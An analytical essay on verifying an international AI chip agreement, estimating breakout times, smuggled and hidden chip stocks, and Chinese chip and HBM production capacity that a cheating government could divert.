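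The finishing line could also be relative, measured by how long a country would need to catch up with a rival that has stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper, models two countries that have agreed to pause. One is six months behind the other and secretly carries on. If it starts when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because 81% of its initial progress comes from picking up what the leader has learned, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes. The paper also assumes that both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret program that starts a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7.

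These are illustrations, as Gan says, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's own judgments. Gan's follower also resumes its entire program, so a country relying on a small hidden reserve would be slower. The direction of change is what matters for a chip agreement. If the agreement lets the stock of chips grow, breakout time can shrink by half even while everyone complies. The 2015 deal guarded against this by capping both the centrifuges and the uranium.

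With a relative line, no one has to say how much training is dangerous, but it is unclear whether catching up with the leader would matter. In one of Gan's cases, the follower overtakes the leader while the leader waits out a full 36-month pause. The leader then restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower broke out successfully if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, but it gained nothing decisive if only the final milestone counts. Gan's agreement model assumes that the temporary lead is what counts.

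Gan's model also shows why breakout time is harder to calculate when the endpoint is a capability rather than a number of operations. It assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so quadrupling the chips only doubles the pace. On that assumption, going from 100,000 to 1.5 million H100e would speed up research nearly fourfold, while under the breakout formula it would shorten the run fifteenfold. The formula is right when the party already knows what to train and only needs to run the job. If the party still has to work out how to build the model, extra chips help less, and simple division won't give the date.

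The most direct finishing line would be superintelligence itself, since that is what people fear. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is meant to delay superintelligence until 2040, so a country that secretly built it before then would clearly have broken out. But nobody knows how many operations that would take, so it can't be put into the formula in advance. Negotiators would probably have to settle on a FLOP figure by convention, with a wide safety margin, and revise it regularly. The IAEA's 25 kg figure is also a convention, but physicists understood bombs well enough to know roughly where to set it.

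### Where chips differ from uranium

Enrichment uses up uranium, so after making one bomb's worth Iran would have had to find another tonne of reactor-grade material. A training run uses electricity and time, but the same chips are available for another run the next day. A party with 500,000 H100e could complete about twelve runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Reusing the chips makes every breakout after the first faster, because the party has already assembled the cluster, but it doesn't shorten the first. If a run failed, the party would also lose only the time it took.

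Another difference is that the owner of a trained model can copy it any number of times, while a bomb's worth of uranium makes only one bomb. One successful training run may therefore be enough, so the gap that FPRI saw between nominal and effective breakout time would be smaller for AI.

The weights of existing AI models are a counterpart to stored enrichment work. A developer can continue training a model it already has, so a breakout run has to supply only the remaining operations. If the target were 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a country already had a model trained with 4 × 10^26, a reserve of 100,000 H100e would need 29 days instead of 146. Iran could ship its low-enriched uranium abroad and show inspectors the empty store, but no country could prove that it had deleted every copy of a model's weights. Developers can also train a new model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation.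 American officials have accused Moonshot, the company behind the Chinese model Kimi K3, of doing this, though Transformer notes that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability comes from it. Both methods shorten breakout time, and a count of hidden chips would not reveal either.

Other demands on a cluster, however, lengthen the breakout time. A centrifuge in a secret plant can spend all its time enriching uranium, but an AI project needs chips for experiments before the main run and for inference after it. In Gan's scenario, a developer going at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. A covert project would have no customers, but if it kept half of 100,000 H100e for experiments, the main run would take 292 days instead of 146.

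Inference causes a deeper problem, because a finished model may do little until someone runs it on a large scale. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to use about eight times DeepSeek's entire effective computing power to run an automated research "intern" in 2026. If the danger lies in thousands of copies of a model working together on AI research, the breakout calculation should not stop at the end of the training run. A party could train the model legally, or steal it, and then break out by running it on enough hidden chips. The formula has no target for inference. An agreement could define one, such as a number of copies running for a number of months, but it would be even harder to justify than a training threshold.

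The remaining difference is that better algorithms keep lowering the number of operations needed for a given capability, whereas better bomb designs can reduce the amount of uranium needed only so far. If the number of operations fell threefold in a year, roughly the present pace according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the 146 days would shrink to 49 with no new chips. An estimate tied to a fixed legal threshold would stay the same even though the capability could be reached sooner.

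The MIRI draft's research restrictions are meant to prevent this, but much research on algorithms needs very little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculates how many innovations in a catalogue of past ones would have been blocked by a cap on computing power. A cap of eight H100s, half the draft's limit for unmonitored chips, would have blocked only about half of them, and researchers could have partly got around it by running their chips for longer. A chip ceiling is therefore unlikely to stop algorithmic progress, though it might slow it.

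As dangerous runs need fewer chips, hidden chips become harder to find, because inspectors must search a whole country for a smaller building. The change matters less for declared chips, since inspectors watch every chip in a monitored building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, concludes that as the requirement shrinks, preventing escape from monitored facilities would remain feasible, but detecting hidden capacity would become intractable.

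## How many existing chips could stay undeclared

The breakout formula uses the number of hidden chips, which nobody can count directly. Inspectors would have to estimate it by subtracting the chips they had seen from the total that should exist. The possible error in that estimate depends mostly on the quality of sales records, and the best evidence about their quality comes from the Nvidia chips smuggled into China.

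### The chip balance

For the whole world, the sum is short:

unaccounted-for stock = chips made − chips retired or destroyed − declared stock

For a single country, inspectors would also add imports and subtract exports.

Nvidia has already done something like this for one customer. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The missing 50,000 seem to be mostly a newer model, the B200, so they count as about 111,000 H100e. At 40% utilization, they could finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 130 days.

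The unaccounted-for chips may not be a hidden reserve, though. They might be in China, but they might also be in a warehouse or a building that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model of the case allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

The IAEA does the same calculation for nuclear plants and calls the result "material unaccounted for". Inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the answer with what is there at the end. In a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, the two almost never match, because scales and samples are slightly off and some material sticks to the pipes. The inspectors then have to judge whether these errors could explain the gap, and in a large plant they often could. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1%, 80 kg could go missing and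 be mistaken for measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, so 80 kg would be enough for about ten.

Chips should be easier to account for because they are separate objects, like sealed fuel assemblies, for which the IAEA expects records to match the count exactly. Errors would come from paperwork, such as a sale recorded under the wrong buyer, or a server resold or a dead board thrown away without a record. But a small share of a huge stock is still a lot of chips. The table below shows what 1% of the world's stock could do at 40% utilization, leaving out assembly. The last row uses the stock that the AI Futures Project assumes for the start of 2029 in its Plan A scenario.

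| World stock (H100e) | 1% of the stock | Days to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million (sold by the end of 2025) | 200,000 | 73 |
| 50 million (projected for the end of 2026) | 500,000 | 29 |
| 200 million (Plan A scenario, start of 2029) | 2,000,000 | 7 |

Each country would benefit from only part of the error. China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so 1% of its stock was 20,000, which would take two years to complete the same run. For the United States, 1% was about 140,000. Honest mistakes also partly cancel out, since records overcount some chips and undercount others. A government building a reserve would make sure that all its errors were undercounts.

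Nobody today could get the error down to 1% for China. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own factories. With smuggled chips, its total could have been anywhere from 1.5 million to 2.8 million, a range wider than the entire legal stock.

A government could also overstate how many chips it has retired. If 3% of a country's million chips fail each year and the government reports 5%, it can hide 20,000 working chips a year. Inspectors could prevent this by insisting on seeing every dead chip, but they could not inspect chips that owners threw away before the agreement.

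Counting the chips in operation wouldn't show how many are undeclared either. About 4 million of the H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running, presumably because most were in transit or waiting for data centers to be finished. A hidden reserve of boxed chips would look much the same in the records and would draw no power.

Inspectors could account for 71% of the world's stock of AI chips by dealing with the five largest American owners. The other 29%, nearly 6 million H100e, is much more scattered. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the ownership figures come from analysts' estimates, company statements and financial disclosures, and that Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the owners it groups as "Other". Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists some buyers outside the largest companies, including businesses that want their own hardware for privacy and scientific institutions such as the US national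 laboratories. Governments outside the United States also support "sovereign AI" projects, which made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Even these seem to belong mostly to companies, so a government that wanted to declare its national stock honestly might have to ask many private firms what they had bought.

### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated smuggling separately from the supply side and from the Chinese market, then combined the two estimates.

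On the supply side, it collected indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 that alleged chip diversion. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro, account for nearly nine-tenths of that. Some employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, are under indictment in the United States, accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending the servers on to China. The remaining cases are far smaller, and the smallest involves a college student with six A100s.

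The total may include false or exaggerated allegations, as well as diverted chips that never reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers there. The total also omits undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's median guess is that about a quarter of all diversion has been detected, which is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. Epoch assumes a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about the earlier shipments.

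The estimate depends most on this guess at the detection rate. Epoch AI gives a range of 10% to 80% in the main text, but the upper limit is 60% in one of its notes. If 200,000 H100e of the alleged diversions were real, the true total would be 2 million H100e at a detection rate of 10%, 800,000 at 25% and 250,000 at 80%.

The estimate from the Chinese market multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Many sellers had a few dozen at a time, but one described an order of 2,000. For that year, Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then scales the result up, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips go through sellers like these and that buyers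 arrange the rest themselves.

Since all these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew a random value for each input from the range Epoch considered plausible, calculated the total, and repeated this many times. The spread of the totals gives the interval.

| Evidence | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from the supply chain | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
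| Resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined interval is narrower than either of the others because Epoch AI averaged the draws from the two models, with more weight on diversion, so a high draw in one could offset a low draw in the other. The two kinds of evidence are not independent enough to justify this narrowing, because several cases appear in both lists and Epoch AI thinks reporters and prosecutors probably saw some of the same chips. A safer estimate is that smugglers brought in between 200,000 and 2 million H100e.

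*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an older estimate for 2024 alone. Its median is about 140,000 smuggled chips, but the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. For the same year, Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips, or 159,000 H100e. Epoch converts the CNAS figure to only 103,000 H100e because CNAS assumed that more of the chips were old A100s.

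CNAS modeled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud business abroad, order chips in bulk directly from server makers or chip companies, and send some of them on. The suspicions about Megaspeed fit the second route well. As a rough check, CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

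The estimates agree fairly well, but this is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because they are largely not independent. Epoch AI took the design of its resale model and some of the input ranges from CNAS. A third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward to get 452,000 H100e through 2025. The diversion evidence is the only largely independent check, and it depends heavily on two cases that no court has decided.

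### Why smuggled chips are only a proxy

These numbers measure how many chips got past American export controls. The number a government could hide from treaty inspectors might be far lower or far higher.

The number might be lower because the smugglers only had to hide the chips from American officials and the companies that sold them. Once the chips were in China, their owners had little reason to conceal them, since buying and using them there was legal. Chinese military units even named the models they wanted in public procurement documents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. Most of the smuggled chips are probably doing ordinary work in ordinary data centers, where inspectors with a right of entry could count them.

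The smugglers also faced weak enforcement. They used simple tricks, such as labeling shipments as tea or toys. CNAS calculates that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double what the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, spends each year on enforcing them. Two governments whose security depended on an agreement would presumably spend more on enforcing it.

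But the cheater would also be more capable. The known smugglers were mostly traders working for profit, who had to advertise to find customers. A government would not need to, and it could use its intelligence services, order companies to falsify their inventories, and store the chips on military bases.

Whether China could organize this on a large scale is disputed. *China's ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul*, a 2025 Bloomberg article, described company filings that laid out plans to gather a large number of banned Nvidia chips at a site in Xinjiang. Bloomberg asked more than a dozen people who knew about American smuggling investigations or the Chinese black market, and all of them thought China had some banned chips but doubted that it could coordinate a covert network big enough for the plan. The Supermicro charges have since made that doubt harder to sustain.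 If the charges are true, a few employees and one front company diverted servers worth up to $2.5 billion, with no known help from the Chinese state.

Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to come close to the largest American companies. That matters for commercial competition, but a covert project with a single aim could do a great deal with a few hundred thousand chips.

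The smuggling record also can't be used to estimate how many chips the United States could hide. American companies can buy as many Nvidia chips as they can pay for, so they have never needed to smuggle them. An American government that wanted a hidden reserve would have to misreport chips that it or American companies had bought legally at home. Chinese negotiators would have to worry about such misreporting at least as much as Americans worry about smuggling, because the American stock is about seven times as large as China's.

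The smuggling estimates cover only hardware that physically entered China, so they leave out chips that Chinese companies legally rent in foreign data centers. Rented chips in Malaysia, for example, would be declared by Malaysia if a treaty counted chips by location, but perhaps by Singapore if it counted them by owner. If the two countries used different rules, some chips could go undeclared.

### What a government could divert before signing

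The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI computing power China could hide in its Plan A scenario, where the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. The forecasters assume that China starts competently diverting chips a year earlier, and that the US government carries out the plan's policies just as competently. Their 80% interval is that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their median is 1.5 million H100e, before accounting for the chance that someone later discovers the diversion.

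With 200 million H100e in the world by then, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, and the median is about 1.5 million (0.75%). In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e, while open projects use roughly 100 million for AI research. This gap is the main reason the forecasters expect a covert project to advance slowly.

A one-year head start matters a lot when the stock is growing this fast. Going from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 200 million three years later means growing about 2.15-fold a year. At that rate, more than half of the stock on the day of signing is less than a year old. A government that starts a year before signing can therefore try to obtain most of those chips before they reach their first owner, when no treaty requires anyone to report them.

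As the world's stock of chips grows, chips hidden earlier also become a smaller share of it. The 660,000 smuggled H100e would fall from about 3% of the stock at the end of 2025 to 0.3% in 2029. They would hardly matter compared with what everyone else has, but a training run takes the same number of operations however many chips the rest of the world has. At 40% utilization, a reserve of 1.5 million H100e could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under half an hour. Whether a hidden 1% is tolerable depends on whether the agreement is meant to keep a cheater from catching up or to prevent particular training runs.

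The forecasters' interval seems low, since even the bottom of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate was about 1.4% of the world's stock at the time. The forecasters could still be right, because many smuggled chips would turn up as soon as inspectors arrived, and the smugglers had about two years instead of one. But their interval assumes competent American enforcement, and the enforcement CNAS describes was under-resourced. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and are still substantially uncertain.

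### Tracing the other 98.5%

The claim that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips presumably restates the same estimate, since 1.4% is the top of the range for what China could hide. Most of the work would be visiting very large data centers. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview about Plan A, write that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare. These data centers can use the output of an entire power plant, so they are hard to hide. But the 99% describes where chips are when nobody is trying to conceal them, and a government with a year to prepare could keep some of its new chips elsewhere.

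For chips outside the big data centers, *Introducing Plan A* relies on the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. An investigator would start with the chip designer's sales, trace each batch to the company that built it into servers, find out who bought the servers, and then inspect them. The price of the chips helps, because a purchase of several thousand H100s costs more than $100 million and leaves invoices, customs forms and bank transfers.

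Chips are most likely to go untracked when someone resells them, because the original seller's records may correctly identify the first buyer but omit the second. In the Supermicro case, according to the indictment, the front company had nowhere to store or use the huge number of servers it was ordering. Comparing its orders with its floor space would have revealed the mismatch.

A single inspection isn't enough to keep track of chips either. A broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, which was so large that Nvidia's rules required its staff to inspect the installation. All 2,400 chips are nevertheless on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. CNAS proposes requiring owners to notify the American government of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would help track chips after the first sale. The rule would do little to track the millions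 of chips that have already changed hands.

Investigators could do better if they could identify individual chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that modern graphics processors can prove their identity cryptographically. Each chip contains a unique secret key. A server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with the key.

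The time the reply takes also shows roughly where the chip is. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the round trip was at most 2,000 km and the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. It locates a chip only to a region, but that is enough to reveal that the chip is not in the country its owner claims.

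*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that regulators use this kind of information to decide where to investigate and to find stolen or missing chips. CNAS points out that it would also show which exporters had handled the smuggled chips.

The list of chips that failed to reply would be the most useful result for a chip balance. It would turn a gap of 50,000 chips into 50,000 serial numbers, each with a last known buyer whom investigators could question. The list would be much longer than the number of hidden chips, because many of the chips that didn't reply would be broken, in storage or on closed networks for good reasons. A hidden chip that replied would reveal its region, so its owner would have to keep it offline, where it would stay on the list, or extract its secret key and have a machine elsewhere reply for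 it. Extracting keys from hundreds of thousands of chips would be a large project, unless the owner found a flaw that all of them shared.

These methods work best when the party doing the checking also controls the records. American investigators could demand Nvidia's sales data, while their Chinese counterparts would have to trust what Nvidia and the American government gave them. For chips made in China, the positions are reversed. Chinese companies hold the sales records for Huawei's chips, and the Chinese government could have those records rewritten before any inspector arrived. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI. Even an accurate list of finished chips would leave out the parts for making more. IFP's *The H20 Problem* notes that Huawei stockpiled chip dies and high-bandwidth memory before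 export controls took effect.

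## Domestic chip production as a source of excess chips

A country with its own chip factories can build a hidden reserve after signing an agreement, even if it had none when it signed. It can also store chip parts and finish the chips when it wants them. China is the main case because its companies design and make AI chips at home, while American designers rely mostly on factories in Taiwan.

### From wafer to server

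A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 cm across. Machines print circuits on it layer by layer, and workers then cut the wafer into rectangular dies. In an AI chip, the logic die does the calculations. Manufacturers can't print a logic die larger than about 850 square millimeters, so designers often put two in a chip.

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because slower memory would leave the logic die idle much of the time. HBM is ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stacked eight or twelve dies high, with tiny vertical wires running through the stack. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* explains that HBM is much harder to make than ordinary memory because manufacturers have to get the stacking, wiring, cooling and testing right in addition to making the dies.

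A packaging plant joins the logic dies and the memory stacks by placing them side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very dense wiring. One packaging mistake can waste several good parts, and Epoch AI assumes that only 80% of the packages for Huawei's Ascend chips work. The plant tests the finished chips, and server makers mount them on boards and in racks.

An advanced logic wafer typically spends roughly three months in the fab, and packaging and testing take about another six weeks. Memory wafers can go through their own fab at the same time. Assembling servers typically adds a few weeks. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a wafer to the finished chip, so a government that orders extra wafers on the day it decides to cheat will wait about five months for the first extra chip.

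Yield, the share of output that works, falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In Epoch AI's example, a defect density that left 70% of the 137 mm² dies for a Huawei phone chip working would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies usable. The formula gives about 18% for the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller.

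### Why memory limits China's output

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's logic dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A single-digit percentage of that capacity would be enough for over a million Ascend dies. The report estimates that Huawei could build more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for every logic die that Chinese fabs could make, but no more than 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone.

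The Chinese HBM comes mainly from CXMT, the country's largest maker of DRAM. CXMT can process around 300,000 wafers a month, but it used only about 5,000 of them for HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's newer estimate also finds that memory is what limits Huawei in 2026. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascends during the year, of which fewer than one in six have Chinese HBM:

| Ascend model | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
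|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Together these come to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of what Nvidia will probably ship in the same year. That is still a lot for China, whose total supply, including computing power rented abroad, is roughly 2.8 million H100e according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

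Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They were about right about how many chips Chinese HBM would support, but Huawei seems to have got around the shortage by designing the 950PR, which needs no HBM. The 950PR moves data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, and Huawei intends it for one stage of inference. A covert project would get less training out of it than its H100e rating implies.

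Even the type of memory in the 950PR is uncertain. Epoch AI infers from the chip's speed and a purported photograph that it isn't HBM, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that a card built on the 950PR carries 112 gigabytes of HBM from a maker that Huawei won't name. Inspectors would need to settle this to estimate Huawei's output from its memory supply, because it affects half of the Ascends made in 2026.

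The shortage is still severe. CXMT plans to begin limited production of HBM3E, a more advanced generation, around the end of 2026. However, only 20% to 30% of what it makes is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* adds that Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised their chip prices by 20% to 50%, as memory costs complicate their efforts to expand production.

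A shortage of memory is unlikely to protect an agreement for long, though. Epoch AI uses forecasts that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei could then make around a million H100e a year using only Chinese HBM. A much rougher calculation for 2030, based on optimistic assumptions, gives 12 to 18 million. An agreement signed in 2029, as in the Plan A scenario, would have to deal with far more production capacity than China has now.

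### Parts that no chip count includes

Before SMIC could make enough logic dies, Huawei obtained them from TSMC, in breach of American export controls. It bought the wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo, and Epoch AI reports that it paid roughly $500 million. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies this way, a stockpile they call a "die bank". An earlier SemiAnalysis report calculated that that many dies would be enough for 800,000 of the older Ascend 910B and about 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two dies each.

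The memory came mostly from Samsung. On December 2, 2024, the US government announced controls on HBM, but purchases remained legal until the end of the year, with full compliance due by December 31. Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that month. Chinese companies had also been buying before the announcement, because the press had reported for months that controls were coming. They ended up with about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

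Judging from Epoch AI's totals, a 910C counts as about 0.8 H100e. The die bank was therefore enough for about 1.1 million H100e and the memory for about 1.3 million, before losses in packaging. Huawei had built some of these parts into chips by the start of 2025, but a treaty inspector who counted only finished chips then would have missed most of the stock. Negotiations over a chip ceiling would probably be public and take longer than a month, so a party would have plenty of time to stockpile parts.

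Parts are also cheap and small. A government that wanted enough for 100,000 H100e would need about 125,000 working 910Cs, or parts for 156,000 if a fifth failed in packaging. At the prices implied by the TSMC purchase, the logic dies would cost about $54 million. The 1.25 million memory stacks would cost about $300 million at $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI considers a very conservative price for smuggled memory. The total is around a tenth of what 100,000 H100s cost at release. The parts use no electricity and would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

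Turning them into chips would require a packaging plant. At Huawei's 2025 rate of about 67,000 finished Ascends a month, this would take two months. China is strong in packaging, and companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades.

The scarcest part limits how many chips such a reserve can yield. Dies can't train anything without compatible memory. For example, the old Samsung stacks don't suit the 950DT, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the remaining ones in more 910Cs. A party that hoarded parts would also end up with chips that were out of date by the time it made them. Because chips need both dies and memory, inspectors could concentrate on memory, which fewer companies make.

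Counting memory would not be easy either. Patel and colleagues expected China's foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei still had enough for 280,000 910Cs at that point, or about 220,000 H100e. Both groups are among the best informed outside the industry, and their estimates differ by enough HBM to make a serious hidden reserve by itself.

Some HBM also entered China after the controls took effect. According to Patel and colleagues, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied HBM packaged with chips that didn't work, so that buyers in China could recover the memory. Analysts became suspicious when the companies' published monthly revenue jumped. Epoch AI estimates how much HBM they supplied by treating the excess revenue as memory sales, and calls the result highly speculative.

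### Breakout with the factories running

The basic breakout formula assumes a fixed number of chips. A party that also produces chips has more of them each day. If it starts with N chips and adds r a day, then after T days its chips have done this much work, measured in chip-days (one chip running for one day):

chip-days = N × T + r × T² ÷ 2

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 14.6 million chip-days at 40% utilization, since 100,000 H100e take 146 days to complete it. Write W for that amount and solve for T:

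T = (√(N² + 2 × r × W) − N) ÷ r

With 100,000 H100e at the start and 20,000 more each month, r is about 658 a day:

T = (√(100,000² + 2 × 658 × 14.6 million) − 100,000) ÷ 658 ≈ 108 days

The extra chips save 38 days, and by the end the project has about 171,000 H100e. This assumes that each new chip joins the run on the day it leaves the factory. A real project would add chips in batches and lose time with each batch.

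| Added each month (H100e) | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Days, starting with 100,000 | Days, starting with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 146 | – |
| 3,700 | 5% | 135 | 490 |
| 20,000 | 27% | 108 | 211 |
| 73,000 | 100% | 76 | 110 |

Modest production does little to shorten breakout time for a party that starts with a large reserve. A party that starts with no reserve depends entirely on production, and its breakout time is inversely proportional to the square root of output, so halving that time requires producing four times as many chips a month.

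The table also assumes that finished chips are already leaving the factory. If the government first has to order more wafers, they take about five months to become chips, and by then a run on the original 100,000 H100e would already be over. If it has dies and memory in storage and needs only six weeks for packaging and testing, the run takes 124 days. A stock of parts helps in a breakout mainly by avoiding the months of fabrication.

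How much diversion an agreement can tolerate depends on how long a cheater is willing to wait. At the current pace of AI progress, the practical limit for a covert run is four and a half months. A project starting with no chips would need about 47,000 H100e a month to finish in that time, nearly two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output. If an agreement slowed progress enough to extend the limit to 740 days, the project would need only about 1,600 H100e a month, or 2% of that output.

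These percentages would be far smaller for a government that could divert Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100e in 2026, so diverting 20,000 a month would take about 1% of its output.

Assuming 40% utilization may be too generous for Chinese hardware. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but never completed a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. At 20% utilization, the 108 days become 183. Chinese developers will presumably get better at using Ascends, especially if they have no choice.

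### Diverting output from a known fab

The easiest way to make undeclared chips is to use an existing factory, which requires no new equipment. Finished chips can be diverted immediately, and chips diverted as wafers are ready within five months.

Diverting 20,000 H100e a month would require only about 2,000 wafers, roughly 3% of SMIC's advanced capacity. One wafer has room for about 140 of the dies in an Ascend 950. If 35% of the dies work, each chip needs two, and a fifth of the packages fail, a wafer yields about 20 chips, or 10 H100e. The wafers could come from lines that officially make phone chips, since SMIC uses the same generation of technology for both. Inspectors who watched only the AI production lines would miss them.

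Low yields are the best cover for hidden production, because an inspector can count the wafers that enter a fab but not how many of the dies should have worked. If 30% of the HBM CXMT made were usable and it reported 20%, it could hide a third of its good output, and outsiders would find the reported figure believable. The obvious remedy is to make factories hand over every rejected die and to test a sample, but that would mean handling millions of rejects a year, and the company would have commercial reasons to object.

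The layout of the buildings can also make production harder to monitor. SemiAnalysis reports that an automated overhead track carries wafers between two SMIC fabs, so that they work as one continuous clean room. Inspectors posted at the doors of one fab would not see wafers moving to the other.

Excess chips would mostly show up as gaps in records, which inspectors could look for by comparing the number of wafers with dies, dies with packages, and packages with servers. Huawei says that customers have deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" built from 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each is a full system of 384 chips, they contain about 384,000 of the roughly 610,000 910Cs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei made by the end of 2025. Inspectors would then have to find the other roughly 226,000 in smaller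 systems or storage.

While chips are scarce, customers would also notice a large diversion. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so if the government took even a quarter of the output, some customers would be short of chips. The government could order its companies to keep quiet, but many employees would know.

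At present, memory would limit such a diversion more than logic would. To make 20,000 H100e a month from 950DTs, the project would need about 200,000 HBM stacks a month, or 2.4 million a year. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026.

### Expanding production after leaving the agreement

A government that openly leaves the agreement doesn't need to hide its factories, but it has to build up output before the other side responds. Suppose the agreement had stopped all production of AI chips, and China restarted it at Huawei's 2026 rate with no reserve. The first chips would appear after five months, and the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could be finished 110 days later, just under nine months after the restart. If Huawei had only as much Chinese HBM as it has in 2026 and no substitute, output would be about 10,000 H100e a month and the run would take around 15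 months from the restart. That's close to the one-year breakout time that American negotiators wanted from the Iran deal.

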